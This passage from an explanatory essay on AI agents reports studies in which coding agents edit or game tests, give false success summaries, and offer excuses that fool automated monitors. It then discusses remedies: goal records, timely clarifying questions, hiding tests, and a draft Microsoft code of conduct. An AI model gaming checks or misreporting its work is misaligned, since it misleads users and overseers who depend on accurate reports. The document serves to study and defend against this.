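The feedback experiments give a little evidence about this. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. If agents gamed the tests only after the harness had rejected an honest attempt, the rate with a single submission should have been close to zero. However, the agents could run the tests themselves before submitting, so some of the 33% may have followed failures that the harness didn't count. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% under different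 instructions, which shows that it had no fixed aim of passing tests regardless of what the user wrote.

In Epoch AI's test, the transcripts show that both models recognized that rerunning would falsely inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye leave open how far the reruns were due to intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In other cases, the written reasoning contains no sign of a decision. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety site, observes that a model often writes only something like "Let me summarize what I've done" before misrepresenting its work.

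The same post reports that models that cheat more in agentic tasks also make up plausible answers to impossible questions more often, such as questions about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. It treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency to produce something that looks like an answer. If so, some false reports can be explained without a hidden goal, and calling them substitutions would wrongly imply that the agent chose to replace one goal with another.

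Automated monitors face the same difficulty. Zhong and colleagues gave records of successful cheating to two Claude models and asked them to detect it. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, the specification required the agent to stop relying on outdated option names, but the altered test passed only if an old name took precedence. The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, gave the old name precedence and justified this as compatibility with older software, and the monitor accepted the explanation. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

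It is therefore safer to apply the catalogue to what an agent delivered and reported than to what it intended. For example, a dispatcher with a thermometer and a copy of the report can check that South got warm crates and that the report didn't say so.

### Keeping a record and asking in time

One remedy is to give a language-model agent the kind of goal record that symbolic agents have. The truck's record could contain the original request (twelve cold crates by noon), the current goal (eight cold, four warm), the reason for the change (refrigeration failed at 9:45, no ice) and the name of whoever approved it. A harness could then reject any final report that omits the difference between the two goals.

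Such a record would make undisclosed goal changes harder, but the agent would probably write it. An agent that falsely claims success could also write a false entry, so someone still has to check the outcome against the original request independently. The best evidence that goal records are useful comes from agents such as MIDCA, whose goals are formulas, and a request in ordinary language is harder to compare with the goal that replaces it.

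Agents also need rules about when to ask the user questions. In its published specification for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The model must still decide when a question is appropriate, which is hard because an agent that asks about everything saves its user little work.

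One way to decide whether to ask is to compare average scores, using the earlier point values for the truck. Taking warm bandages to South is worth 30 points after subtracting points for the drive. Taking warm vaccine there is worth −6, and stopping at East is worth 0. If the agent thinks the two loads are equally likely and doesn't ask, its best choice is to drive to South, for an average of 12 points. If it asks first, it drives there only with bandages, for an average of 15. Asking is worthwhile if the trouble it causes the dispatcher counts for less than 3 points. If the agent were already 95% sure that the crates held bandages, asking would raise the average by only 0.3 points.

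The agent also doesn't have to wait at North for the reply, because it will go to East next whether South gets warm crates, gets nothing or collects its crates from East. It can ask at 9:45, leave at once, and still use an answer that arrives an hour later, when it has finished unloading East's own crates. An agent that asks as soon as it finds the problem, and meanwhile does the work all the options share, loses much less time than one that stops to wait.

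### Removing shortcuts and allowing failure

Designers can also remove some shortcuts. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. This prevented test editing, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still tailor their code to the tests. In the simulated company, designers could similarly withhold permission to rename other users. This approach works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of, and a symbolic agent's list of alternatives has the same limit.

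Microsoft has proposed a more general rule, that a model must fail its task if it could complete the task only by meaningfully violating the company's code of conduct. The rule is in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft for the company's own MAI models, which Microsoft opened to a six-week consultation in September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) says the code takes priority over the policies of the business that deploys the model, which in turn take priority over the user's preferences.

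This is a strict ranking like the one in Khan and Lespérance's logic. It makes abandonment an acceptable result, unlike the scoring of many agent tests. As Hennis points out, a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as its designers intended, and support staff should know this before users complain.

The draft also covers persistence and disclosure. Autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, after which the model needs new authorization to continue or restart. A sensible condition would end the hundreds of retries. Models also may not obscure the record of their actions or hide information from human auditors, and Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that they may not hide their reasoning. An accurate record helps an auditor who reads it, but the dispatcher still needs a message about the warm crates.

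The rule about failing is less useful when several weaker goals are all permitted. The truck's agent could take warm crates to South or leave cold ones at East without breaking a rule against deception or resisting control, so it would still need to know what the crates contain, or ask. There is also no evidence yet of how well models follow the draft. Microsoft was not using it to train models when the consultation opened. It plans a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027.
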